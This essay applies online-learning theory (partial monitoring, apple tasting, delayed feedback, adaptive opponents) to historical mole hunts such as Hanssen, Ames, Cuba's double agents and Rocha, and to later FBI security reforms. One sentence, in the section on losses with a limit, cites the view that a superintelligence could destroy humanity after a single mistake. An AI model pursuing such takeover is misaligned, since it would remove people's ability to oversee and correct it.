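Bartók and colleagues classified these games by the regret of the best possible learner against the worst possible opponent over T rounds. In games with finitely many choices, this regret is either zero or grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T. They call the four classes trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. Their proof left out some awkward games. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered those games in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) and corrected errors in earlier proofs.

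Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the classes with a spam filter that can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". Answering "don't know" incurs a loss but reveals whether the message was spam. The same game describes a guard who can accept a loss to inspect a visitor and find out for certain whether he is a spy. The size of the loss determines the class.

| The guard's position | Class | Regret grows like | For T = 1,000,000, constants aside |
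|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection is free | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection costs up to half as much as a mistake | Easy | about √T | 1,000 |
| Inspection costs more than half as much as a mistake | Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| No inspection, and the same signal for everyone | Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

The constants in regret bounds can matter. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019), the classification describes only how regret grows with the number of rounds, and the bounds known at the time for easy games contained a constant that could be arbitrarily large.

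To see why a guard without an inspection is in the hopeless class, suppose that either every visitor is a spy or none is. The guard sees the same thing in both cases, so he must behave the same way. A guard who admits 70 per cent of a million visitors loses 700,000 if they are all spies and 300,000 if they are all loyal. The best fixed policy for either case would lose nothing. Whatever share he admits, he loses at least half a million in one of the two cases. More visitors don't help, because he learns nothing from any of them.

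Suppose he can now inspect visitors, but each inspection counts as one mistake. He can inspect some visitors at random, estimate the share of spies, and choose a policy for everyone else. If he inspects k of T visitors, his estimate will typically be wrong by about 1/√k. If spies make up nearly half the visitors, an error of that size could lead him to choose the wrong policy and lose about 1/√k on each remaining visitor. His total regret is therefore roughly k + T/√k. With a million visitors, 100 inspections lead to a regret of about 100,000 because his estimate is poor. With 100,000 inspections his estimate is good, but the inspections themselves add 100,000 to his regret. With 10,000 inspections, each part is 10,000, for a total of 20,000. The best number of inspections is on the order of T^(2/3), and so is the regret. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos,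 Bartók and colleagues, 2011) describes the same game with a mail program that can ask its user for the right answer, and cites an earlier proof that no learner can beat T^(2/3).

Inspecting would still be worthwhile for the guard if each inspection cost 1,000 times as much as a mistake. By the same calculation, he should make about 60 inspections, and his regret would rise tenfold, to about 190,000. But this depends on his having so many visitors. If he had 1,000 instead of a million, a single inspection would cost as much as getting every one of them wrong. An agency that makes few decisions may therefore find that inspections aren't worth their cost, even when they are available.

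An inspection with a small loss helps for a different reason. When half the visitors are spies, any guess loses 0.5 on average, so an inspection that loses 0.3 is the best choice even if the guard has no interest in learning, and he learns as a by-product. An inspection that loses 0.8 is never the best choice apart from what it teaches him, so he takes an extra loss whenever he uses it.

Antos and colleagues turn this into a rule for games in which the opponent has two options. The rule uses a list of the choices that would be best for some share of spies, ordered from the lowest share to the highest. The game is easy if every pair of neighbours on the list includes a choice that reveals the truth. It is hard if some pair doesn't but the learner has another choice that reveals the truth, however unattractive. The rule also covers the more realistic case in which a missed spy does far more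 harm than a wrongful refusal. If a missed spy does 99 times as much harm, the game is easy whenever an inspection does less than 0.99 times the harm of a wrongful refusal. A reliable background check on a civil servant meets this condition, since it does him less harm than dismissing him for something he didn't do.

A signal doesn't have to reveal the whole truth to be useful. Bartók and colleagues give the example of a seller who names a price to each customer and learns only whether the customer bought. He never finds out how much a customer would have paid, but by trying different prices he can work out which one is best on average. In general, learning is possible if the learner can combine the signals from all his choices to estimate how much better one choice is than another. This supports the view that concealment can defeat trial and error, but only if the opponent hides the truth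 from everything the defender could try. If even one method reveals the truth, the defender's problem is no longer hopeless, even if that method is expensive.

The learner also has to know that the method works, because the theory assumes that he knows the table of signals. In a partial-monitoring game, the opponent can choose what to do but cannot secretly change what the signals mean. An insurer can use an imperfect test if he knows how often it errs. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of fraudulent claims, 1 per cent of honest ones and 5 per cent of all claims. He can calculate that about 5 per cent of claims are fraudulent. But if fraudsters have learned to beat the test, so that it now catches only 40 per cent of them, the same number of flags means that about 10 per cent are fraudulent. He could not detect the change from the number of flags alone. The CIA had the same problem with the polygraph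 that Aldrich Ames passed.

### Apple tasting

In many jobs, only one of the two possible decisions reveals the truth. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) gave this problem its name. As Antos and colleagues describe it, a grower can taste an apple to find out if it is rotten, but then he can't sell it. If he sells it untasted, it may be rotten and he won't find out. The game is easy in the technical sense because tasting reveals the truth, and his regret grows like √T.

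Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, mention two other cases. Users rarely check the mail a spam filter removes, so the filter gets feedback only on the messages it lets through. If a court keeps a prisoner locked up because it predicts he will reoffend, it will never know whether he would have. Banks have a similar problem with the payments they decline.

Raman and colleagues compare the learner with the best of a set of rules. This is a better standard than one policy for everybody, because a rule can treat people differently according to what the learner knows about them. If one of the rules is always right, the number of mistakes over T decisions stays bounded, grows like √T or grows like T, depending on the set. When the learner sees the truth after every decision, the √T case doesn't occur.

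In an example of the √T case, an agency has 1,000 employees, each of whom handles 1,000 secret documents, and at most one of them is a spy who leaks everything he handles. If the agency heard about every leak, it could trust everyone until the first one and lose only one document. But suppose it learns whether an employee is loyal only by investigating him, and a needless investigation is as bad as a leaked document. Investigating everyone is then about as bad as losing 1,000 documents, and investigating nobody may also lose 1,000. The agency makes a million decisions, so √T is 1,000, and by the theorem of Raman and colleagues, it can't keep its worst-case loss much below that.

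A bank may get better feedback. Suppose that one kind of payment is always fraudulent, the other kinds never are, and the bank learns the truth about every payment it approves. It can approve everything until a customer complains and then block that kind of payment, having made only one mistake. The agency is also looking for one culprit among many innocents, but it doesn't find out when it has wrongly trusted an employee.

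Usually no rule is always right. Long and colleagues left open how much this matters, and Raman and colleagues showed that regret over T rounds still grows like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. Regret also depends on the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best non-random learner who sees the truth every time and knows that some rule is always right. If this number is 10 and there are a million rounds, the formulas from Raman and colleagues put the best learner's worst-case regret between about 1,100 and 35,000.

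Until recently, nearly all the known methods for apple tasting made some of their checks at random. Auditors do the same, partly so that nobody can prepare. Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a learner who makes no random choices can learn any set of rules that a randomising learner can, provided that one of the rules is always right. His mistakes grow only slightly faster than √T, so an opponent who can predict every check gains little from it in this game. A real opponent would gain more, because he could behave differently on days when he expected a check, and then no rule about him would always be right.

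### Late feedback

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay does much more damage when an opponent chooses the outcomes than when they come at random from a source that doesn't change. Delay adds a fixed amount to regret in the random case, but with an opponent it multiplies their bound on regret by a factor that grows with the delay.

Their bound for opponents comes from running many copies of an ordinary learning method. Suppose the truth about each decision arrives 999 rounds later. The learner runs 1,000 copies and gives each decision to a copy that isn't waiting for an answer. Each copy then has no delay, but makes only 1,000 of the million decisions. In an easy game, each copy has a regret of about √1,000, or 32, so the total is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 without the delay. In a hard game, the total is about 100,000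 instead of 10,000. If all the answers arrive after the last decision, every decision needs its own copy, and the bound is proportional to T, which is no better than in a hopeless game.

When chance determines the outcomes, the same delay adds only about 1,000 rounds' worth of loss, because old feedback about a cracked wing or a biased coin is still useful. An opponent can make old feedback worthless by changing his behaviour every 1,000 rounds, just as the truth about his previous behaviour comes in. If the CIA really was looking for people like Philby while Ames was spying inside it, its feedback had gone out of date in this way.

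Joulani and colleagues proved only that regret need be no worse than this. It can't be much better either when the learner eventually sees everything, but for games with partial feedback they didn't know whether a better method could reduce the regret. Their bound for games against an opponent also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the learner's decisions. That assumption fails for an agency dealing with a mole, because it may learn the truth in months if it investigates him but wait years if it trusts him, so its mistakes take the longest to come to light.

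### Opponents who react

The classification by Bartók and colleagues covers opponents who produce outcomes at random and opponents who can be as malicious as they like but must choose their whole sequence of outcomes without reference to the learner's actions. It does not cover opponents who watch the learner and adapt, and regret is a misleading measure against them.

Suppose the guard inspects all 1,000 visitors at 0.1 each, and spies hear of this and stay away. His loss is 100. His regret is the difference between this and what he would have lost by admitting the same visitors without inspection. They were all loyal, so he would have lost nothing, and his regret is 100. But if he had never inspected anyone, perhaps 500 spies would have come, and he would have lost 500. A guard who tried to reduce his regret would stop inspecting and let the spies in.

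A bad learner can also have low regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe a learner that keeps repeating a choice after finding that it provokes the opponent into inflicting the maximum loss on every choice in the next round. Its regret hardly grows, because every alternative would have done just as badly in the affected rounds, so the learner is, in their words, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

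They propose a different measure, policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what he would have lost if he had followed another policy from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. In the visitor example, the best fixed policy is to inspect everyone, so the guard's policy regret is zero. The two measures are the same when the opponent doesn't react.

How low a learner can keep his policy regret depends on how long the opponent's memory is. Arora and colleagues prove that if the memory is unlimited, no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T. Their proof uses an opponent who works out which opening move the learner is most likely to make. If the learner makes that move, he loses 1 in every later round, whatever he does. If he doesn't, he loses nothing. A learner with two choices makes that move with a probability of at least a half, so his expected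 policy regret is at least about half of T. His ordinary regret is zero, because his choices after the first round don't change his losses.

The opponent's long memory matters in the proof only because it lets one early choice do permanent damage, and real choices can do that too. The FBI made such a choice when it gave the British the names Elizabeth Bentley had given it, because it couldn't take the names back once Philby had warned Moscow.

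If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can do better by repeating each choice for a while. The opponent's reactions to the previous choice wear off, and the learner can then treat the whole stretch as a single trial. Arora and colleagues prove that with this method, policy regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), multiplied by m + 1 and a constant that depends on the number of choices. For two choices and a million rounds, the main term of their bound is about 21,000 times m + 1, which is 43,000 if the opponent remembers one round and 235,000 if he remembers ten. If he remembers 46, the bound is a million, which is what the learner would lose by getting every round wrong. So in a game of this length the guarantee is useful only against opponents with quite short memories, though with more rounds it covers longer ones.

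These learners also see their own loss after every round, which most people who deal with hidden opponents can't do. Policy regret accounts for an opponent who reacts to the learner, and partial monitoring covers cases where the loss is hidden. Both complications make the problem harder, and a mole hunter faces both, so the hopeful result for opponents with short memories doesn't carry over to him without further proof.

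### Losses with a limit

All these bounds assume a fixed limit on the loss in any one round, usually 1. Raising the limit raises the bounds in proportion. If one mistake can do as much harm as a million ordinary ones, the guard's regret of 10,000 in the hard game is equivalent to 10,000 of the worst mistakes. This is still a good average over a million decisions, and a bank that could pay for all those mistakes might be satisfied with it.

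A guarantee that average regret will shrink is no use to a defender who can be destroyed by a single mistake. Average regret can shrink because a learner makes up for early losses by deciding better later, but a destroyed defender has no later decisions to make. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could destroy humanity after a single mistake. If each of 10,000 mistakes had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 22,000.

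## Does the truth about hidden spies come out in time?

The CIA took more than eight years to find out that Aldrich Ames was its mole, and other defenders have taken decades to find theirs. The FBI's hunt for Robert Hanssen is a good case to study because investigators later reconstructed what he was doing and what the FBI believed at the time.

The Justice Department's Inspector General, who investigates the department's own failings, led that work. His team read more than 368,000 pages of records and interviewed more than 200 people, including Hanssen. They published their main findings in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

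### The hunt for Hanssen and Ames

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence in November 1979. He stopped in the spring of 1981, after his wife found him reading a message from his handlers. In October 1985 he volunteered to the KGB under a false name, and over the next six years he gave it thousands of pages of secret documents. He stopped again in December 1991, resumed in 1999, and carried on until the FBI arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

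Within two months of approaching the KGB, Hanssen had named the FBI's most important Soviet sources, including the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, whom Aldrich Ames had already betrayed in June 1985. The Soviets arrested and executed both men. In 1985 and 1986, the CIA and FBI lost nearly every significant human source they had working against the Soviet Union.

The FBI learned in late 1986 that Motorin and Martynov had been arrested, and it set up a task force of six people. The task force couldn't list everyone in the FBI who had known about the two men, because the FBI had kept poor control of its documents, so it investigated nobody. In September 1987 the task force reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

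Two more teams looked for spies before 1990. One worked through old allegations of spies in the FBI in chronological order. It concluded that there had been two before 1964, but by late 1988 it had only reached the 1960s, and the FBI abandoned the project the next summer. The other team examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Hanssen had betrayed most of the significant ones, but the team suggested that a spy in the CIA was a more likely explanation.

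In 1991 the FBI and CIA formed a joint unit to explain the losses. It obtained compelling evidence against Ames, but its final report, in March 1993, presented him as just one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations. The unit made no such list of FBI employees. Graves recounts that investigators eventually caught Ames by combining a study of his finances with reports from sources. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

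The FBI then concentrated on finding another mole, reportedly even more damaging than Ames. It believed from early on that he worked at the CIA, and it settled on one officer there. The Inspector General considered him an understandable first choice, given what the FBI knew. A long investigation produced no conclusive evidence, but the investigators became convinced of the man's guilt, partly because they thought they had identified him through an objective, scientific process. They sent the Justice Department a 70-page report and asked whether it could prosecute him, although several senior FBI managers doubted that he was the right man. While prosecutors were reviewing the case in late 2000, the FBI obtained information that identified Hanssen as the mole. Graves writes that it came from a Russian source and included physical evidence. The FBI later exonerated the CIA officer.

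In those 14 years the FBI tried several times to explain its losses, but it had no good way to tell which of its methods were failing. For 13 years, nothing clearly contradicted the task force's 1987 conclusion. The investigation of the CIA officer had the same weakness. The investigators expected a careful spy to leave little evidence, so finding little did not persuade them that he was innocent. He was cleared only because someone else turned out to be guilty.

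Catching one mole can also hide another. Ames had betrayed Motorin and Martynov before Hanssen did, so his exposure was enough to explain their loss. The FBI had other reasons to keep looking, but a service that had lost only those two men could easily have closed the case while Hanssen was still spying.

Hanssen also kept track of the mole hunt. He told the Inspector General's team that he had stopped spying in 1991 out of guilt. They were sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for moles. For most of the next eight years he gave investigators no new betrayals to study. In the spring of 1999 he came across the investigation in the FBI's computer system and found out the CIA suspect's name within a day. He decided to warn Moscow and so "save" the innocent man. He also regularly searched the system for his own name and address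 to check whether anyone suspected him.

The FBI received warnings about Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed this, and no rule required him to pass it on. In 1993 Hanssen approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage, said he was an FBI agent and offered secrets. The Russians took this for an American trick and protested to the US government. The FBI investigated but failed to identify him. Either warning might have led the FBI to Hanssen years earlier, so it was partly responsible for the delay.

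### Defectors

A defector can reveal failures the defender did not suspect. In June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer posted to Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. According to the newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta, in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had been a double agent, loyal to Fidel Castro. Their CIA sources said the agency had passed fabricated information from these agents to Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

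Accounts differ slightly on the number of double agents. Coffey's (2012) *Castro's Secrets*, a review in the CIA's own journal of a book by the former CIA analyst Brian Latell, gives more than four dozen. To Vima's *How Cuba Recruits Spies to Penetrate Inner Circles of the U.S. Government* reports that Aspillaga exposed all but one of the CIA's four dozen agents at the time as double agents.

At first there was some reason to doubt Aspillaga. A former American counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald that he sounded "more like a cop" than an important intelligence officer. The official compared him to Anatoly Golitsyn, a KGB defector whose often unsubstantiated claims about Soviet moles had led some people to suspect that Moscow had sent him to mislead the CIA. But Aspillaga gave enough names and dates to persuade the CIA, and a month after he defected, Cuban television began a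 series that supported his story. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes the series, which included hidden-camera film of American diplomats collecting packages in the woods outside Havana. Ten people then held a press conference about how they had fooled the CIA. One of them said the agency had given him a medal. Cuba had an obvious interest in boasting, but its government and a man who had just betrayed it agreed that it had fooled the CIA.

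The accounts agree less about how the CIA went wrong. The ten at the press conference all said they had been working for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA. If so, the agency had recruited people whom Cuba had planted. Coffey writes that Cuba also discovered real CIA spies and turned them. Better vetting of recruits helps against planted agents but does little about genuine ones whom the Cubans catch later. When the CIA learned that nearly all its agents were false, it could not tell from that alone how many had been planted and how many had been turned.

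According to Time, Aspillaga also planned to wait to name 350 Cuban agents abroad until they had had time to get home safely. Anderson and Van Atta reported that Castro, who knew what Aspillaga could reveal, had already recalled some of them. MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012) gives Latell's figure of only four Cuban spies arrested between 1959 and 1995, so the names evidently did not lead to many arrests in the first eight years after Aspillaga defected.

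Ana Belén Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency whom Cuba had recruited in 1984, kept spying after his defection until her arrest in 2001. A defector knows only part of what his service does, because a good service limits what each officer knows.

### Intercepted messages

During and after the Second World War, American codebreakers collected thousands of enciphered Soviet telegrams in a project that became known as Venona. The Soviets had mistakenly issued some cipher keys twice, which let the Americans read parts of the traffic. The telegrams were harder for Moscow to tamper with than a defector's story, since the Soviets had written them for each other and thought them secure.

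But the telegrams usually referred to spies by cover names, and connecting a cover name to a person could take years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviets atomic bomb secrets, appeared in telegrams sent in 1944. Investigators identified him only in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Another cover name, Homer, belonged to Donald Maclean, a British diplomat. The search for him lasted about two years. Kim Philby, who was also a mole, was then the British liaison officer to American intelligence in Washington and could read the evidence against Maclean. He helped to warn Maclean, who fled to Moscow in May 1951. In 1999 Hanssen also read the evidence against a suspected mole and wanted to warn him, but the man turned out to be innocent.

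Major and Oleson's count of Soviet agents in the 1940s draws partly on these telegrams, so it depends a good deal on the Soviet clerks' mistake. Once Moscow corrected the mistake, the Americans could still decipher old messages but could not learn about later spies in the same way.

### Archives

When East Germany collapsed, its citizens stopped the Stasi, the secret police, from destroying most of its files on them. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed nearly all its own files in 1990, but the CIA obtained microfilm of its card index. Evidence from the index helped to identify Rainer Rupp, who had begun passing NATO documents to East Berlin in the late 1970s, and German police arrested him in 1993.

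Vasili Mitrokhin, the KGB archivist whose files also contributed to Major and Oleson's count, spent years copying secret documents by hand and brought his notes to Britain in 1992. The notes identified Melita Norwood, a British secretary who had begun passing secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1930s. She had been retired for 20 years by then, and Britain never prosecuted her. Her employers would have had to apply any lessons about protecting documents from someone like her to an office that no longer worked the same way.

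Archives can show the defender whole networks, including spies nobody suspected. But he gets access to archives only when a government falls or an archivist takes a great risk, and he can't plan for either.

### Losses that nobody notices

The CIA and FBI realized something was wrong after the losses of 1985 because the KGB had arrested so many of their sources at once. If the KGB had left these men alone and quietly fed them false information, the Americans might have gone on trusting them. Cuba did something like this with the CIA's agents, and the agency noticed nothing for more than 20 years.

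By 1993, Hanssen had told the KGB about several double agents whom the FBI was running against Soviet military intelligence. He was puzzled that the Russian military were still dealing with them. Perhaps the KGB had never passed on his warning, or perhaps it wanted to protect him. Either way, an FBI officer who judged whether these operations were secure by whether the Russians dropped them would have concluded that they were safe.

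A service can therefore learn from its losses only if its opponent gains enough by acting on a spy's secrets to accept that the service will notice. The KGB accepted this in 1985 and acted quickly, but the CIA's losses started the mole hunts that eventually caught Ames.

### A spy whom nobody believed in

Manuel Rocha was an American diplomat who served on the staff of the National Security Council in 1994 and 1995 and as ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002. The FBI arrested him in December 2023 on charges that he had been a Cuban agent for more than 40 years (Justice Department, *Former U.S. Ambassador and National Security Council Official Charged with Secretly Acting*). He pleaded guilty and received the maximum sentence of 15 years. Prosecutors traced his involvement with Cuba to 1973.

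An Associated Press investigation published in Newsday found that the government had received several hints about Rocha. In 2006 a defector from the Cuban army told Félix Rodríguez, a retired CIA operative in Miami, that Rocha was a spy. Rodríguez told the CIA, but neither he nor the agency believed it. "We all thought it was a smear," he said. Rocha may also have been on a list of possible Cuban spies that the FBI received in 2010. As early as 1987 the CIA had heard that Castro had a "super mole" in the American government. Some officials now suspect that this was Rocha, but it could have been someone else, such as Montes, who was already spying by then.

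Rodríguez and the CIA had reasons to doubt the accusation. Rocha had a reputation as a strong anti-communist, and Cuba had a motive to smear such people. Suppose only one such accusation in 20 is true. An official who dismisses them all will be right 19 times out of 20, and, as in apple tasting, dismissing the true one gives him no evidence that he was wrong.

In 2022, according to *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General David Newman Delivers Remarks*, an undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban intelligence officer arranged to meet Rocha at a church in Miami. Rocha took precautions on the way to make sure nobody was following him. He then called the United States "the enemy" and described his work as a "grand slam". The FBI might have learned this in 2006 if anybody had thought the accusation worth testing, though by then Rocha had already finished his term as ambassador.

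Even after Rocha confessed, the government did not know everything he had given to Cuba. PBS's *Prosecutors aim to strip U.S. citizenship from diplomat turned Cuban spy* reports that the FBI, the CIA and the State Department had spent two years trying to work it out. Until they know, they can't say which American plans or sources he damaged, or which failures during his years as a spy were his fault.

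### What a late answer can still teach

Hanssen's methods changed while the FBI was looking for him. In the 1980s he relied on documents and on what he had learned in the FBI's Soviet analysis unit. After 1999 he took most of his information from a computer system the FBI introduced in 1995. If the FBI had caught him in 1991 and corrected only the weaknesses he had used by then, it might have tightened the handling of paper and still built a computer system that left its secret files open to any employee who looked for them.

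Other weaknesses lasted for his whole career. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test, never asked him for a detailed statement of his finances, and after he joined, checked his background only once, in 1996. During his last period of spying, the computer system could record his searches, but the FBI reviewed such records only after an accusation. The Inspector General concluded that an audit would have flagged him as worth investigating. Lessons of this kind do not go out of date quickly, so the truth was still useful in 2001, and it led to reforms at the FBI. But the FBI could have learned most of them without knowing who the mole was, by asking what would happen if an employee decided to steal its secrets. Internal reviews had pointed out several of these weaknesses years before.

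A captured spy can also explain what would have stopped him. Hanssen told the Inspector General's team that a serious check on his finances would have deterred him more than anything else. He had deposited thousands of dollars from the KGB in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. His answer deserves some weight because it fits his behaviour, but the team did not always believe his explanations, and he was careless with money. A financial check would not expose a spy who works unpaid out of love for Cuba.

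The defender can try to find moles sooner by recruiting people inside the enemy's service. The Inspector General recommended that the FBI put more effort into recruiting foreign intelligence officers likely to know about moles. This makes sense, since a Russian source exposed Hanssen after the FBI's own analysis had failed. But in his first weeks with the KGB, Hanssen betrayed Motorin and Martynov, two KGB officers working for the FBI. A mole has a strong reason to betray such sources first, because they are among the few people who might identify him. Recruiting more widely may also bring in more sources like the CIA's four dozen Cubans, who could have accused innocent people on Havana's instructions.

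### The spies nobody finds

The delays in the cases above differ greatly, and so do the ways in which the truth came out.

| Case | Spying began | Defender learned the truth | Delay in years | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941 | 1949 | 8 | Intercepted telegrams |
| Ames | 1985 | By 1994 | 9 | Losses, finances and sources |
| Hanssen | 1979 | 2000 | 21 | A Russian source |
| The CIA's Cuban agents | Early 1960s | 1987 | Up to 25 | A defector |
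| Rocha | 1973 | 2022 | 49 | An undercover FBI agent |
| Norwood | 1930s | 1992 | More than 50 | An archivist's notes |

These famous cases may have unusually long delays. But undiscovered spies bias the data toward short delays, because their own delays can't be measured. When Wood and Wiskoff published their study of American spies in 1992, Rocha had been connected with Cuban intelligence for 19 years, Hanssen had first sold secrets 13 years earlier, Montes had been spying for eight years and Ames for seven. The study could not include any of the four, who were among the most damaging spies of the period.

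To see how large this bias can be, suppose that many moles start work in the same year and that each has a 5 per cent chance of exposure every year. The average delay is then 20 years. But after ten years only 40 per cent of the moles will have been arrested, with an average delay of about five years. A researcher who looked only at those arrests could conclude that the service usually catches its moles quickly. If some other moles had no chance of exposure, the arrests would look the same, so he could not tell from them whether such moles existed.

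People who have worked in counterintelligence often believe that there are many undetected spies. CiberCuba's *Durante 60 años nos infiltraron* (2026) reports that James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, guarantees that Americans know only the "tip of the iceberg" of Cuban spying. The State Department quoted him in a report published in July 2026, during a campaign of pressure against the Cuban government. Olson knows the subject well and may be right, but he gave no number, and his experience, like everyone else's, doesn't include the spies who were never detected.

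The best evidence would be a complete list of the agents one foreign service ran against one country over a fixed period, and a record of which ones the country had caught before it saw the list. Together they would give the country's detection rate. The list would have to come from the foreign service's own records, because one that investigators compiled from confessions and arrests would leave out the spies who escaped detection.

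Nobody has such a list for Russia or Cuba, whose intelligence services are still operating. The East German card index comes closest, but it also includes people who were not agents, and most of the files showing what each person did are gone. Researchers would have to decide which names belonged to real spies before calculating anything.

Even a complete list could mislead, because intelligence services don't always know who their spies really work for. The CIA's files on Cuba in 1986 would have listed about four dozen American spies there. If Aspillaga was right, nearly all of them were working for Castro, and a historian who calculated Cuba's detection rate from public arrests would have wrongly concluded that Cuban counterintelligence was failing. A second, independent list would help catch such errors, and statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how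 many cases are missing from both.

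## Did spy-catching improve once the truth was known?

Aldrich Ames's arrest in 1994 gave the CIA and the FBI an answer they had wanted for eight years, and both acted on part of it. The CIA built a new system that strictly limited who could see information about its most sensitive human sources. The FBI had already assigned more squads to espionage and begun working more closely with the CIA. The Justice Department's Inspector General credits this effort with the prosecutions of Ames, Harold Nicholson of the CIA, Earl Pitts of the FBI and David Boone, formerly of the National Security Agency.

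The FBI did much less to check its own staff. After Ames's arrest, managers in its National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests, but the most senior officials refused, largely because they feared false positives. Ames had explained his spending with stories about family wealth, and Robert Hanssen was telling similar ones, but the FBI still didn't require Hanssen to disclose his finances in detail. When it looked into his background in 1996, questions came up about his money and his contacts with a Russian defector, but nobody pursued them.

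Nobody can say whether a polygraph would have exposed Hanssen, since Ames passed his. But a polygraph in 1994, when Hanssen was between two periods of spying, might have deterred him from resuming. He said after his arrest that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great.

### How many innocent people fail

The senior officials had reason to worry. A polygraph records signs such as pulse and breathing while an examiner asks questions. These vary by degree, so an agency has to decide how suspicious a result must look to count as a failure. A stricter standard catches more spies but also fails more loyal people.

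Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and gives each employee a test that produces a score. Loyal employees' scores follow a bell curve, and spies' scores follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. Most spies therefore look more suspicious than most loyal employees, but the groups overlap.

| Share of spies the agency wants to catch | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal failures per spy caught |
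|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 8 | 1,232 | 154 |
| 50 per cent | 5 | 227 | 45 |
| 20 per cent | 2 | 22 | 11 |

Ten spies in 10,000 is also a very high proportion. At the rate Taylor and Snow suggested, one in 100,000, the middle standard would fail about 4,500 loyal employees for every spy it caught.

How much harm this does depends on what happens to the people who fail. If the agency dismisses them, the middle standard ruins the careers of 227 loyal people to remove 5 spies. If it quietly checks their bank accounts and computer records, most of them may never suffer for it. If this second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 5 loyal people and 2 or 3 of the spies under suspicion, but the two checks together would miss three-quarters of the spies. In October 2002 the FBI adopted a similar programme to manage the risk from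 employees whose polygraph results looked deceptive or inconclusive, or whose finances looked odd.

### Angleton's mole hunt

A second check is useful only if it can clear people. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, hunted for Soviet moles for about a decade without such a check.

*Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (Robarge 2009), a study in the CIA's own journal, argues that Angleton had good reason to start looking for spies. Agents and operations were exposed one after another between 1959 and 1963, which made it obvious that something was badly wrong in Western intelligence, and the Soviets had been good at planting spies since the 1920s. But Angleton's only guide was the KGB defector Anatoly Golitsyn, and he had no other source, human or technical, to check him against. Angleton kept relying on Golitsyn even as the defector's claims became more and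 more fantastic.

Angleton came to believe that the KGB had moles high in the CIA who were helping it plant false agents on the agency, according to *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011). Anyone who believes this can explain away almost any evidence against it. If a new Soviet source contradicts Golitsyn, perhaps the KGB sent him to do so. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB defector, came under exactly this suspicion. CIA officers put him in solitary confinement and interrogated him harshly, though Robarge doesn't fully accept the common claim that Angleton gave the order. Tennent Bagley, Nosenko's CIA handler, later wrote a book arguing that Nosenko was a plant.

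The theory also damaged the CIA's ordinary work. An internal CIA study of the theory, known in the agency as the "Monster Plot", found that it hampered the search for new sources and cast doubt on existing ones. Officers distrusted information from anyone they considered tainted, even when they could have confirmed it. The study did not measure how much intelligence the agency lost as a result.

The CIA later compensated victims of the mole hunt. The only Soviet agent known to have been inside the agency in Angleton's time was code-named Sasha, and Robarge judges that he did less damage than the hunt. Angleton and his staff did help to uncover Soviet spying in several Western countries. But he largely ignored the Cubans, among others, while Castro's service was filling the CIA's list of agents with its own people.

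Clare Petty, a former member of Angleton's staff, eventually decided that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB agent, and Angleton's own way of reasoning gave him no good defence against that conclusion. Angleton lost his job in December 1974, after the New York Times reported on the CIA's operations inside the United States. Robarge writes that an "anti-Angleton orthodoxy" then set in at the agency. It may have made CIA officers slower to suspect a colleague when their Soviet sources disappeared in 1985, but it is hard to separate that effect from people's ordinary reluctance to suspect a colleague.

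The officials who refused random polygraphs in 1994 were therefore guarding against a mistake that an American agency had made. Their refusal also had a drawback that they could not yet see, because Hanssen was still undiscovered.

### What the FBI changed after Hanssen

The Inspector General wrote in 2003 that the FBI's security had been based on trust, and made 21 recommendations. His office later checked what the FBI had done and published the results in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007).

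| Recommendation in 2003 | Position in September 2007 |
|---|---|
| A permanent unit whose only job is to ask whether the FBI has a spy in it | The FBI set up a unit in 2002 but gave it two other programmes to run. It had only just agreed to take them away |
| Yearly financial disclosure | In place since August 2003. About 10,000 employees had to file in 2006, and the target was 19,000 by 2008 |
| Random polygraphs | In place since August 2003. The number of people subject to random or periodic tests rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005 |
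| Audits that catch improper computer searches as they happen | Considerable progress, with the details classified. The old case system was still vulnerable |
| One central store for warnings about employees | Not yet in place |
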